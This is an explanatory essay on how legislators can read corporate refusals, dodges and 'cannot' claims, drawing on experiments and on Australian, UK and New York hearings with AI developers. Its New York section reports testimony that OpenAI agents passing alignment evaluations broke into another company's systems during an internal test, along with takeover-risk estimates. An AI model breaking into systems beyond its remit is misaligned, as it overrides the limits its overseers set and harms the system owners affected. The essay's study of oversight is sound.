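| Chance of a bad fact before the refusal | After it, if 60% of good companies refuse | After it, if 10% of good companies refuse |
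|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 32% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

Two senators can hear the same refusal, reason correctly and still disagree, because one trusted the company beforehand and the other did not.

Nobody has measured these percentages for AI companies, so a legislator has to estimate them. The most useful evidence on *b* is what comparable companies do. If three rivals have published the figure, an innocent company would probably have given it. If any competent lawyer would advise a client not to answer, for example because of a pending lawsuit, the refusal means very little.

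A committee can also lower *b*, the chance that a good company refuses, by making it easier to answer. Suppose that 60% of good companies would refuse to answer in public but only 10% would refuse in private, while 90% of bad companies would refuse either way. Refusing a private hearing then raises the estimated chance that a company is bad to 69%, compared with 27% for refusing a public one. The effect is smaller if the committee may later publish what it hears, as in Australia.

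Repeated refusals are easy to overcount. If a company refuses ten questions because its policy is never to discuss testing, the ten refusals provide little more evidence than one. If a company that answers other questions freely decided separately to refuse each of the ten, the refusals would be much stronger evidence.

### People trust silence too much

Unravelling also requires an audience that suspects the worst, and many people don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player, the sender, learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and had to either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer they came, and senders earned more the higher the guess.

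In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher reveals it, and receivers guess 1 when a sender reveals nothing. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld numbers. Receivers' guesses matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged the senders rather than guessed carelessly. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

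This helps defend the explanation that senders stay silent out of self-interest. If receivers treat silence as a 3, the average of all five numbers, a sender with a 1 or a 2 earns more by staying silent. The senders in the experiment were good at predicting how trusting their audience would be. A company with unfavorable information that expects a trusting committee has the same incentive not to answer.

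Players were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback revealing the numbers that senders had hidden. Committees rarely get such feedback either, because most withheld facts never come out. Long experience of hearings may therefore correct a legislator's judgment less than one would expect.

### Listeners miss answers to a different question

A witness who answers a different question may escape suspicion because the audience does not notice the switch. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments on this. In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. Some viewers saw the moderator ask a speaker about health care, and others saw him asked about illegal drug use. In every version he gave the same answer, about universal health care. Viewers then picked the question he had been asked from a list of four, so guessing would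 have been right 25% of the time.

Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% picked the right question when the speaker had answered it, but only 39% did when he had dodged it. When the researchers told viewers to concentrate on whether they liked the speakers, 25% picked the right question after a dodge, no better than guessing. When they told viewers to watch whether the speakers answered the questions, 69% did. Nearly a third of this group still got the question wrong, although Rogers said in Pacific Standard's *Great Debate* that people with this goal "are great at it".

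Dodges worked best when the question asked was similar to the one the speaker answered. In the second experiment, with 243 people, the speaker gave the same answer about health care to a question about drugs or to one about the War on Terror. Of the listeners, 54% remembered the drug question and 70% remembered the War on Terror question. They also rated the speaker lower after the War on Terror question, where the dodge was more obvious. In the third experiment, with 275 people, viewers rated speakers on a six-point scale of trust, liking, honesty and ability. They gave 3.24 to a speaker who smoothly answered the wrong question and 2.78 to one who answered the right question with pauses and "um"s. An engineer who struggles to explain a test result may therefore make a worse impression than a lobbyist who smoothly avoids the subject.

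The size of the effect varied. In the third experiment, 67% of viewers remembered the question despite the dodge, compared with 39% in the first. Forgetting a question is also not quite the same as believing that the speaker answered it, although in the first experiment 40% of those who saw the dodge specifically chose health care as the question's topic.

The fourth experiment, with 288 people, tested whether showing the text of the question on the screen during the answer helped people remember it. After a dodge, 88% remembered the question when the text was shown, compared with 39% when it was not.

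### What carries over to committee staff

Neither set of experiments used committee staff. Unlike people watching a debate, staff often wrote the question themselves, and they can read it beside the answer in the transcript. Rogers and Norton gave the health care answer in writing to 48 other people, and 94% matched it to the right question. Staff who read a transcript to find gaps should do at least as well with an equally crude dodge.

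Company witnesses can dodge more subtly. A witness asked how many tests a model failed may describe how the company runs its tests. The answer stays on the subject, and listeners confuse similar questions, so they may not notice the switch. Some switches also take technical knowledge to notice, such as the one Mitchell described from training data to fine-tuning data.

The members who ask the questions are closer to the people in the experiments. They listen live and have only a few minutes to form an impression of the witness. Their interest in politics may not help them notice a dodge, since voters in the first experiment noticed the dodge no more often than non-voters, though voting is a crude measure of interest. Members may also infer too much from silence, unlike the laboratory players, who inferred too little. For example, a senator who has campaigned against a company may treat any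 refusal to answer as proof against it.

Expertise may also change what companies disclose. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* presents a theoretical model in which firms withhold less when investors are more likely to be informed already. If the same holds for legislatures, companies will give fuller answers to staff who have read the system card and spoken to outside testers, even before those staff have caught anyone evading a question.

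A committee could easily show its question on screen, but it would have to show the full wording. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" might make dodging easier. Almost anything a developer said would fit under the caption "AI safety".

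## Refusals and deferred answers in the Australian Senate

In 2024 an Australian Senate committee asked Amazon, Google and Meta what data they used to train AI, first at hearings and then in writing. The written answers show more reliably whether a company is withholding something, because a witness at a hearing may not know the answer, but a company with weeks to reply can ask the staff who do.

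The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, with Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party as chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens as deputy chair. The committee described the companies' answers in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of its final report. All three companies said that they train on publicly available information and that website owners can opt out with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated programs should not copy. The committee also asked about data that outsiders cannot collect, such as what customers say to a smart speaker at home or write in a private message, and called the answers "largely opaque".

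### Amazon and Google on their customers' data

Amazon and Google appeared on 16 August 2024. A senator asked Matt Levey, Amazon's head of public policy for Australia and New Zealand, whether Amazon trained its models on the films, books and recordings in Prime Video, Kindle and Audible. Levey said he was "not familiar with the answer" and took the question on notice, according to the Australian Society of Authors. Sheldon told him this "defies belief".

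It is quite believable that Amazon's policy executive in Australia did not know, as the executive had said. But the committee also put the question in writing on 9 September, and on 9 October, nearly eight weeks after the executive's reply, Amazon declined to answer it: "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data". Amazon presumably knows what its sources are if it has a policy of not disclosing them.

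The committee quotes no reason for Amazon's policy. Trade secrecy would be a weak reason to withhold a yes-or-no answer about Audible, but authors and narrators might learn from the answer whether they had grounds to sue.

Amazon's refusal is only weak evidence that it used their work, because its policy would have led to the same reply if it had not, and other developers were secretive too. The committee cited the May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores models on 100 indicators of openness. Amazon's Titan scored 41, Google's Gemini 47 and OpenAI's GPT-4 49, and developers in general disclosed least about their data.

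Levey was more forthcoming about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. He confirmed that Amazon used a "limited number of voice recordings" from people's homes to improve the service, but he did not know whether they included Australians' recordings. When the committee sent written questions about Alexa data, Amazon referred it to the company's terms of use and privacy policy. The committee found that these documents did not answer most of its questions. Amazon handles the recordings itself, so it presumably knew more than it had published.

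Google's Tulsee Doshi, a product director for responsible AI, gave one clear answer. She said Google does not train on customer data from Google Cloud and Workspace, its services for organizations, unless the customer has given written permission or opted in. When a senator asked about Gmail and Google Books, she replied that "our models are trained on publicly available information from the web". The committee then listed 28 Google products and services and asked which had supplied user data for training. Eleven days later Google gave the same answer and referred to its privacy policy.

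Google's answer is more informative than the committee acknowledged. If the company trains only on public information, it does not train on private emails. But some Google products hold public material, such as restaurant reviews and sample pages from books, and the answer does not show whether Google trained on it. Google could have answered yes or no for each of the 28 products, but it gave one sentence for all of them, so the committee had to guess which ones Google counted as public.

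### Meta and the posts since 2007

Meta appeared on 11 September 2024. Its witnesses were Melinda Claybaugh, its global director of privacy policy, and Simon Milner, its vice-president of public policy for the Asia-Pacific region.

Sheldon asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to feed its AI products. Claybaugh answered, "we have not done that", according to Jake Evans's 2024 ABC report, *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*.

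Shoebridge challenged this at once. He told Claybaugh that Meta had decided to scrape all the photos and text from every public post Australians had shared on Instagram or Facebook since 2007, unless they had consciously set those posts to private. According to Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI*, he asked, "That's actually the reality, isn't it?" and she replied, "Correct."

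As reporters paraphrased it, Sheldon's question left Claybaugh two ways to say no truthfully. "Posts" could include private posts, and Meta says it uses only public ones. "As far back as 2007" could refer to the age of the posts or to the year when Meta began training on them, and nobody was training products like these in 2007. The two dates are easy to confuse, as Duncan Evans did when he wrote in *Meta executives confirm tech giant scraping public data since 2007* that Meta had been scraping data since 2007 to train its AI products.

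Shoebridge's version removed both ambiguities. He named the two platforms and the kinds of content, limited the question to public posts, and made clear that the date referred to when people had shared them. He also stated the exception for private posts, so Claybaugh had nothing to correct. Because he asked her to confirm a statement, any answer other than yes or no would have looked evasive.

It also helped that the main fact was already public. Meta had said in 2023 that it trained its models on "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook", as Information Age noted. The admission therefore revealed less than the headlines suggested, although it made clear how far back the posts went and that Australians' posts were among them. Claybaugh probably misunderstood Sheldon's question or took it too literally, since a deliberate lie would have contradicted Meta's published statement. The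 exchange shows that a precise question can get a company to confirm what an informed questioner already suspects, but it is weaker evidence that such questions can bring out secrets.

Once Claybaugh had conceded the main point, she answered several follow-up questions. She said Meta did not use data from the accounts of under-18s, but when Sheldon asked about public photos of his own children on his account, she acknowledged that Meta would use them. *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that making an account private would prevent future scraping but would not undo past use. Claybaugh also said directly that Europeans could opt out and Australians could not because of European law, and that Meta would comply if Australia adopted the same controls.

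She could not say whether Meta used posts that adults had written as children. Milner took on notice two questions about CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to track misinformation on Meta's platforms. Brookes reports in *Meta admits scraping Australian users’ posts to train AI* that senators asked how the tool worked and why Meta had closed it. Meta certainly had that information, and Milner was senior enough that he may have had it too.

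The committee sent Meta detailed written questions on 27 September and received the answers on 24 October. Meta reconfirmed that it used public posts. It did not say whether it also used content from its messaging services, Messenger and WhatsApp, or posts that today's adults had written as children. Meta probably knew the answer to the second question, because whoever designed its filter to exclude under-18s would have known whether it went by a user's age at the time of posting or their current age.

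The committee said Meta also failed to answer its written question about photos of children on adults' accounts. Claybaugh had already answered the question at the hearing.

The missing answer about WhatsApp is harder to interpret. WhatsApp encrypts personal chats so that Meta cannot read them, and the company could apparently have said "no" for those chats without any downside. A legislator who assumed the answer was "yes" might well have been wrong.

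One of the committee's complaints is unfair to Meta. Senators asked how a Facebook user in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to the training of AI that would not exist for over a decade. Claybaugh said, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know", and Meta did not answer a written follow-up. The question was an argument about consent. Meta had no undisclosed fact to give, and only a concession was likely to satisfy the senators.

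### The committee's conclusions and the government's response

In its final report, published in November 2024, the committee criticized a "glaring absence of transparency" among developers. It said Meta, Google and Amazon had evaded questions about copyrighted data, personal information and their users' data. It listed the "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" among its reasons for recommending that the law classify general-purpose AI models as high-risk. Their developers would face stricter requirements on testing, transparency and accountability. Some of the companies opposed the classification, partly because they thought compliance would be burdensome.

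The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) also recommends requiring developers to be transparent about the copyrighted works in their training data, and to license and pay for them. Elsewhere the committee accused developers of "overt and explicit theft" from Australian copyright holders. The companies' answers cannot support that charge, since Amazon's refusal to answer does not show whether it trained on any Kindle books, and whether such training breaks the law is a separate question.

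Sheldon was blunter than the report, saying "Meta must think we're mugs" if it expected people to believe that someone who uploaded a family photo in 2007 had consented to AI training 17 years later. Dudley-Nicholson's *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos* quotes him and reports Milner's defense that more local data could reduce bias in Meta's models. Milner conceded that the company's 20,000-word privacy policy was onerous, but said that asking users to opt in every time would be "extremely annoying for most people across the internet".

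After the hearing, Lazzaro asked Meta why it did not offer an opt-out everywhere. A spokesperson replied that people could delete personal information from their chats with Meta's AI assistant, and that some could object to the use of their data, depending on where they lived. Chats with the assistant are separate from old Facebook posts, and the right to object depended on local privacy law, and Australia's did not require an opt-out.

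The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about 17 months after the report. It said that existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach. It had funded an AI Safety Institute with A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but the institute "will not be a regulator". The government replied to the recommendations in themed groups. It did not commit to a dedicated AI law or a duty to disclose training data, and readers have to infer this from what the response omits.

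The government ruled out an exception to copyright law for text and data mining, which could have let developers copy works for training without permission. It had also consulted on a small claims forum for minor copyright disputes. Both steps favor authors, but an author who wants to sue still needs evidence that a company used the work, and Amazon had declined to give that information. The government's response created no new duty for developers to answer the questions they had avoided in 2024.

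### Anthropic's written answers in 2026

On 12 March 2026 Anthropic gave evidence to another Senate committee, which was examining the integrity of information about climate and energy. The company's only witness was Evan Frondorf, head of external policy and partnerships for its safeguards team. Senator David Pocock, an independent, asked about Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. The department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it rejected new terms for military use of its models, and Anthropic had sued.

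Frondorf said he could not comment on the case and took the question on notice. But he did say the company supported lawful defense and intelligence uses except for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Senate received Anthropic's written answers on 17 March, five days later. According to Information Age, the company wrote that a government that disagrees with a contractor should move to another supplier and "should not resort to threats or retaliation".

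In this case the delay produced a fuller answer because the company had five days to decide what it could safely write during a lawsuit.

Anthropic answered two other questions in full. Peter Whish-Wilson, a Greens senator, had asked whether it had lobbied the US government for a national fossil fuel target for data centers. The company said it had not, and added that its "public energy advocacy" had focused on expanding all forms of generation, including renewables. The added statement is narrower than the denial because it covers only public advocacy, and lobbying can also happen in private.

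The other answer concerned the cost of connecting data centers to the electricity grid. At the hearing, Frondorf said that Anthropic expected to pay for grid upgrades "in any market where we build infrastructure". In writing, the company said that it had publicly committed to cover the full cost of these upgrades and "would extend that commitment to Australia". The written answer is firmer, but the commitment still depends on Anthropic building infrastructure. In the same month, the company said it was exploring extra capacity in Australia through partners, using existing infrastructure, and the commitment might not apply to that capacity.

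Anthropic gave better answers than Amazon and Meta had in 2024, but it was asked easier questions. All three questions gave it a chance to defend its conduct or repeat a popular promise. None was about its training data or the safety tests its models had failed, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic is more open than its rivals.

The same inquiry had also invited Meta to a hearing. Meta replied with its *Letter to Climate Integrity Committee* (2026), which the committee received on 19 January. The letter describes the company's policies, and this format let Meta choose which topics to cover. For example, Meta wrote that its content rules apply whether or not AI made the content, and that it had signed an industry accord against deceptive AI in the 2024 elections.

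In May the Senate began an inquiry that could test promises like Anthropic's. The terms of reference in the Senate's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) cover the effects of data centers on energy and water, and "existing and future deals" between the government and global AI companies. The Senate gave the inquiry to a permanent committee, which can summon witnesses, and asked for a report by 16 November 2026. The committee could ask Anthropic whether its promise covers capacity it rents, and which upgrades it would pay for. Anthropic's answers would be easier to check than answers about training data, because electricity networks and water utilities keep their own records of what a data center uses.

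### Whether deferral produces fuller answers

Several subjects came up both at a hearing and in writing, which makes it possible to compare the answers.

| Company and subject | At the hearing | In writing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: training on Prime Video, Kindle and Audible | Witness did not know | Refusal |
| Google: data from its consumer services | Trains on public information | Same answer |
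| Meta: posts by adults who were children at the time | Witness did not know | No answer |
| Meta: children's photos on adults' accounts | Yes, if public | No answer |
| Anthropic: dispute with the Department of War | Position on military use, but no comment on the case | Criticism of the government's conduct |
| Anthropic: paying for grid upgrades | Expected to pay wherever it builds | Commitment extended to Australia |

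Only Anthropic's written answers added substance. The sample is small, and the 2024 committee's report focuses on the answers that annoyed the committee, so the full record of written answers may be better. Still, the pattern fits the explanation that extra time helps a witness who lacked a fact or needed clearance to speak, but only lets a company that does not want to disclose the fact word its refusal more carefully.

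Amazon took 30 days to answer and Meta took 27, compared with Anthropic's five, but their answers were no fuller. Meta's answers arrived on 24 October and the final report came out in November, which left senators little time to press for what was missing. A committee that wants to follow up needs an earlier deadline, or a second hearing after the written answers arrive.

Amazon's reply shows that written questions can be useful even when the company refuses to answer. At the hearing, senators could not tell whether Amazon was hiding the answer or its witness simply didn't know. The written reply settled this because it was a refusal on the company's behalf. A committee could learn this sooner by asking in writing whether anyone at the company knows the answer and, if so, on what ground the company withholds it.

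## Claims that something cannot be done, measured or promised

Amazon's written reply to the Australian Senate was an open refusal. When a company says it cannot do what a legislator asks, the reply is harder to judge because "cannot" has at least four meanings.

Suppose a committee asks a developer how often its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice last year, and the developer replies that it cannot say. The count may be impossible because the developer deleted the conversations. It may be too expensive because doctors would have to read millions of them. There may be no agreed method because doctors who read the same conversations disagree about which advice was dangerous. Or the developer may have the count and be unwilling to publish it.

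A summons would help only if the developer is unwilling to provide the count. If a full count is too costly, the committee can accept one based on a random sample of conversations. If doctors disagree about what is "dangerous", it can ask for several counts, one for each definition. If the records are gone, it can ask which records the developer will keep in future.

A company decides how much to spend on an answer, so "too costly" is hard to distinguish from "unwilling." Something impossible can also become possible within a year or two, so a legislator should note the date of the claim as well as its wording.

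### OpenAI's evidence on copyright

In its 2023 inquiry into large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked OpenAI for its position on training with copyrighted works. It also asked, "What are the options for building models without using copyrighted data?" In evidence dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI (2024) replied that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It said this was because copyright covers almost everything people write or draw, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of code. It added that a model trained only on public domain books and drawings from over a century ago might be "an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs.

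This claim covers only the leading models of late 2023, not every useful model. It also concerns all copyrighted material, including material used with permission. A newspaper article is still copyrighted after the newspaper has sold OpenAI a license to use it. The claim therefore does not mean that OpenAI had to train on works without their owners' consent, though a hurried reader could easily take it that way. OpenAI defended that practice separately, by arguing that copyright law does not forbid training.

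The committee had asked for options, but OpenAI discussed only the least promising one. It did not consider recent works that anyone may reuse, or a model trained entirely on works whose owners had agreed. Yet in the same answer, OpenAI listed licensed information as one of its three main sources of training data and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press. These omissions were partly due to the committee's wording, because "without using copyrighted data" also excludes licensed works.

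In June 2025 the Common Pile project tested one of the missing options. It collected eight terabytes of text that was either in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone reuse it. The 30 sources included scientific papers, open-source code, US government documents and UK Parliament debates. The project used this text to train two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters. The first was trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the second on two trillion.

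The second model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, which was trained on the same number of tokens but not limited to openly licensed text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Comma scored about 50% and Llama 2 about 46%. Comma was also better at writing code. It did worse on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, scoring about 64% to Llama 2's 76%. Personal blogs and hobby sites may help models learn that kind of knowledge, but few of them carry an open license.

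But Llama 2 was already two years old, and its seven-billion-parameter version was never a leading model. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is only slightly larger and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, scored about 77% on MMLU. Much of that gap probably comes from the amount of text and computing power, not from the text's copyright status. Still, the Common Pile does not contain 36 trillion tokens. The project shows that researchers can build a useful small model from open text, but not whether anyone could build a leading one.

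The project also does not contradict OpenAI's sentence as written, because most openly licensed works are still under copyright. Their owners have given permission in advance.

Another version of the claim is that developers cannot get permission for what they need. OpenAI had signed its licensing deal with the Associated Press before it wrote to the Lords, and Sam Altman had told US senators that creators should benefit from the technology. Large publishers can clearly sell licenses to developers, but it would be much harder to license a forum with a million anonymous contributors, many of whom nobody could now find.

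Anthropic's dispute with a group of authors also helps to separate whether a developer needs copyrighted books from what they cost. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train models on them. He did not extend this to the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded to build a library. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The company may well have needed copyrighted books to build a competitive model, but it did not need pirated ones, since it was also buying millions of books. The settlement did not decide whether developers must pay authors to train on lawfully bought copies.

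OpenAI's literal claim that a leading model needs some copyrighted text holds up. The stronger claim, that it needs text whose owners have not agreed to its use, is unproven. Getting permission to use books and newspapers seems possible but expensive. Getting it from ordinary internet users may be close to impossible in practice because their writing is so scattered.

### Google on payment and lists of web pages

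The Lords committee returned to the subject in a later inquiry into AI and copyright. On 13 January 2026 it heard from Roxanne Carter, who leads Google's policy work on copyright, and Guy Gadney, who runs Charismatic.ai, a small British AI studio. The chair, Baroness Keeley, thanked them for coming because other platforms "did not feel able to do so" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026).

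Keeley asked whether rights holders should receive payment when AI systems use their works. Carter talked about balance and Google's history with the creative industries, and said Google did not believe it should have to license content that is freely available on the web. Keeley told her she was "not really answering the question". Carter then said plainly that Google would not pay to train on freely available web pages, but would pay for access to content such as archives.

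Carter's answer was more useful than OpenAI's in 2023 because she said Google thought it should not have to pay, not that payment was impossible. Legislators can debate that position on its merits. Gadney thought anyone who uses copyrighted material commercially should give the owner some financial recognition. He also said the law was too unclear for him to explain to investors why AI systems should pay for training.

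Carter did claim impossibility when the committee asked about record-keeping. Viscount Colville asked why Google considered it too difficult to report its training data in detail. Carter said that listing the data by web address would amount to summarizing the internet, and that "the scale of the operation is just too vast, even for Google". She said Google could report only broad categories, such as licensed content, crawled content and public datasets.

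Colville had a good counterexample. A paper that Google published in 2020 describes how its researchers cleaned web pages for training, for instance by deleting lines that contained the words "privacy policy". A program that does this has to open every page, and it could record each address as it does so. The Allen Institute for AI later published a copy of the paper's dataset, C4, with the address of each of its roughly 365 million English pages, which shows that such a list is possible.

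Today's datasets are far larger, and Google may have thrown away some of the addresses or never received them, but those are problems of cost and record-keeping. The length of the list matters less than Carter suggested, because a novelist, for example, would search it for her own website and wouldn't have to read it all.

Carter had a stronger case on opt-outs for individual works. Only a website's owner can set its robots.txt file, and an author's work may appear on many sites the author does not control. Lord Knight therefore asked for an opt-out that applies to a work wherever it appears. Carter replied that this would need a reliable registry of who had licensed what to whom, which "simply does not exist". Knight pointed out that cryptocurrencies run on reliable registries and asked whether such a registry was really technically impossible. "It could be," Carter said, and then explained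 that owners keep changing their licenses and would struggle to keep a registry up to date.

She describes a system that would be costly and that nobody has agreed how to run, but not one that would be impossible. Knight's comparison also has a weakness, because a cryptocurrency registry records payments made on the registry itself, while a copyright registry would have to track contracts that people sign elsewhere.

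Colville also said many developers had objected that detailed disclosure would threaten security and competition. He described a "black box" in which a regulator or the UK's AI Security Institute would hold all of a model's training data. Rights holders could learn whether their own works were in it without seeing anything else. Carter had not heard of the idea and offered to reply in writing. A policy executive can reasonably want to consult engineers before answering, though Colville was surprised that a senior one did not know of the idea.

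Carter also tried to reassure the committee by claiming that a problem could not occur. Baroness Wheatcroft worried that models could reproduce an author's writing. Carter said that this had been very rare and was now "not happening as much as it originally was". When Wheatcroft said that the possibility remained, Carter replied, "I do not think it does, actually." But Carter had just said only that it was happening less often, which means it could still happen. Legislators should examine claims that a problem cannot occur as carefully as claims that a company cannot do something.

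### The New York hearing on catastrophic risk

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council asked four developers to give a number for the risk of disaster. The council has far less power over AI companies than Congress, but it was considering ten AI bills and took the hearing seriously. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the committee consisted of all 51 members, for the first time since 2022, and that two former researchers testified under subpoena. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and that Speaker Julie Menin planned to go to court over this.

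Menin asked each of the companies' four witnesses to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", and none gave a figure. The witnesses were Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations; Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities; and policy directors from Google and Meta. Their job titles are from Chen (2026), *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

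*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) quotes Dwyer as saying "I don't know" and adding that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Dwyer said OpenAI should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called this answer "flippant at best". Dwyer then said that what mattered was "the commitment to safety", and that OpenAI was committed to it.

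Dwyer's first answer was better than Menin allowed. Dwyer directly admitted not knowing the risk, and if any figure from 1% to 20% would rule out training a model, the exact figure within that range does not affect the decision. The size of the risk still matters, because a chance of one in a billion would change the decision. Dwyer also set a standard, so Menin could have asked whether OpenAI had made an extremely strong case for the models it was training that day, who had reviewed that case and whether the council could read it. The second answer was less useful, because Dwyer talked about a commitment that nobody can measure instead of the risk.

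BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'* paraphrases Meta's Shane Cahill as saying that he did not have the "precise quantifiable framework" in front of him. Menin called the inability to quantify the risk "troubling at best". Cahill's reply seems to imply that Meta has such a framework, in which case the council could ask for it in writing. If Meta has no framework that puts a figure on the risk of catastrophe, his answer was more misleading than Dwyer's "I don't know".

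Menin's question would have been hard to answer even with good data, because she did not specify the catastrophe, the time period, or whether she was asking about one company's models or every company's.

650 KENI's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the companies also could not guarantee that they would accept legal responsibility for harm, or that their systems would always obey safeguards. The source is weak because the radio station labels the article as AI-assisted and the article quotes nobody on either point. Readers can look for the exact words in the full record of the ten-hour hearing, available through BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026).

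If the report is right, the answer uses "cannot" in two senses. No developer can honestly guarantee that a model's safeguards will always work, since people keep finding ways around them. But legal responsibility depends on choice and law, and a company can promise to pay for harms it cannot prevent, as with the warranties that Grossman described. A policy executive may lack the authority to make such a promise at a hearing, but the company's board could decide on it later. The council had good reason to ask, because it was considering a private right of action, which would let people sue AI companies.

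### How engineers put a number on a rare disaster

Legislators may expect a figure because other dangerous industries produce one. In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened at their plant by breaking it into smaller failures that have happened often. They list the events that could start an accident and work out which safety systems would have to fail for those events to damage the reactor core.

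For example, suppose that a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. Its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and when they do, the operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The chance of core damage from this sequence in any year is:

1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/200,000

The engineers repeat the calculation for every sequence they can identify and add up the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

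Aviation regulators used the accident record to limit how likely a catastrophic failure could be. Large passenger aircraft once had about one serious accident per million hours of flight, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each destroy it, so they required the chance of each to be no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight.

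Even figures with this much evidence behind them can be too low. Multiplying the chances of separate failures underestimates the risk if one event can cause several of them. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. By then at least five power reactors around the world had melted down in about 15,000 years of combined operation, or roughly one per 3,000 years of operation, though this averages over very different designs.

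The method does not yet work for loss of control of a frontier model. Nobody has a complete list of the ways it could happen, and developers replace their models too quickly to build a long operating record. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so thousands could fail together, and a model that finds a way around one safeguard may get around others in the same way.

Developers may also misjudge the failures they do see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the council that the field is "more like psychology than engineering". He described OpenAI agents that had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and still broke into another company's systems during an internal test. Gioino reports that, according to Kokotajlo, OpenAI took days to find out about the break-in.

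More testing would help, but testing alone cannot show that a risk is tiny. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests in a row, a statistician can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion attempts would require passing about three billion tests. Even that result would apply only to situations like those tested.

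Aviation regulators also have no method they can trust for estimating the probability that an aircraft's software will fail. Instead, they require stricter development and checking for code whose errors would be more dangerous. Dwyer's "extremely strong case" resembles this approach, except that a regulator decides whether an aircraft maker has done enough, while OpenAI would judge its own case.

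### Personal estimates of the risk

People in the industry have given numbers despite the lack of a method. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 20%. At the New York hearing, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", and Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control.

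These are personal judgments about different events, so they cannot be combined into an industry estimate. They do show that the companies' witnesses could have offered a guess, and Graham could have cited his own chief executive's. But Menin asked them to "quantify" the risk, and "I don't know" can be the most honest answer to such a question. The council might have mistaken a guess for a measurement. A low guess would have been especially unhelpful because it could have reassured members without evidence.

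The answer that a risk cannot be measured becomes less satisfactory with time if the company does little to measure it. In 2023 the Lords committee asked how likely a catastrophe was and whether there were credible warning signs for the next generation of models. OpenAI gave no figure then either. It described its voluntary commitments and a new team that would develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and called the measurement of such risks "still nascent". Nearly three years later, the council could have asked Dwyer what those tests had found, what OpenAI had spent on measuring the risk and which parts of it OpenAI could now estimate.

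### Follow-up questions

A legislator who hears "we cannot" can ask which meaning the witness intends. These questions make it harder to leave the word vague.

| Possible meaning | Follow-up question | Answer that would support this meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Technically impossible | "Has anyone done this on a smaller scale, and what prevents you from doing it on yours?" | A specific obstacle that outside experts confirm |
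| Too costly | "What would it cost, and what could you give us for a tenth of that?" | An itemized estimate and an offer of something smaller |
| No agreed method | "Which methods have you tried, and how far apart were the results?" | Several results, with the assumptions behind each |
| Unwilling | "If the law required this of every developer, how would you comply?" | A workable plan, which shows that the company could do it |

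The last question can be very effective. Meta told Australian senators that it gave Europeans an opt-out because European law required one, which showed that it could offer Australians the same. Colville asked Carter a similar question about what Google would do if the UK required detailed reporting of training data. She said that Google would have to see the details. A draft rule listing the required records would have made that answer harder to give.

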